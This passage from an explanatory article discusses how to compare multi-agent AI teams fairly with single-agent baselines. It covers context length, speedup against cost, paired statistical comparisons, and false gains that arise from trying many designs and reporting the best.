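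When evidence is split among agents, a fair test compares the team that communicates with a silent team that has the same split. It also includes two versions of free sharing, one in which every agent starts with all the facts and one in which every agent must send all its facts. If it is easy to move all the evidence to one place, a single agent that has all of it is a stronger baseline. In the test with the invented candidates, such an agent was right 92.5% of the time using 777 tokens. A team is worth considering only if moving the evidence is impractical, as with camera images on a slow radio, or if privacy rules forbid it.

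The research institute Epoch AI argues in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that one agent can't simply use as many tokens as a team does, because models handle very long contexts poorly and earlier work clutters the context. If one agent does five independent 20,000-token jobs in a row, it starts the fifth with 80,000 tokens of old work in its context, while five agents doing one job each start with none.

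This may explain part of Anthropic's result. One of the test questions was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

To test this, the designer should gradually lengthen the material and look for the length at which the team overtakes a single agent using the same total tokens. The single agent should be free to work in pieces, writing short notes and clearing its context after each piece. If it then keeps up with the team, the benefit came from fresh contexts and didn't require several agents.

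A team that only matches a single agent's accuracy may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the speedup of their programming teams, repeating every trial five times because the models' response times varied. On the jobs with the most independent parts, the median speedup was 2.19, significantly below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

The speedup matters only if the team's results are as good as the single agent's and the time saved is worth the extra money. Suppose one agent takes 60 minutes and costs $2, while a team takes 15 minutes and costs 3.75 times as much, or $7.50. The team saves 45 minutes for an extra $5.50, or about 12 cents per minute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the person waiting values the time.

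The single agent should also be allowed to save time in ways that don't involve teammates. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so part of that saving may not require a team.

### Differences that are only noise

Many of these comparisons show differences of only a few percentage points, which are often within the range of chance. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared configurations of an agent system on 200 paired runs. The configuration without coordination succeeded in 34 runs where another failed, and failed in 24 where the other succeeded. It led by 5 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 2 points behind to 12 ahead. In one batch of runs, two configurations differed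 by 18 points, but a second batch did not reproduce the gap. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn that uncertainty of up to about 15 points is larger than many of the gains that designers of multi-agent systems report.

In the meeting example, the agents with the radio succeed 78.4% of the time, and the silent agents with extra looks succeed 80.3% of the time. If each run used separate meetings, the designer would need about 3,700 meetings per run for this difference to be twice its standard error.

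Running both systems on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. In one of Tran and Kiela's comparisons, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, only the sequential team was right on 72, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 979. The single agent's 4.4-point lead has a standard error of about 1.2 points when the questions are paired and 1.9 points when they are treated as separate samples.

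A designer who tries many arrangements and reports the best one can also find a gain that doesn't exist. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search among 20 team designs that were all exactly as good as a single agent. The winning design showed a false gain in 24.6% of cases when judged on the tasks used to choose it, and in 2.0% when judged on fresh tasks.
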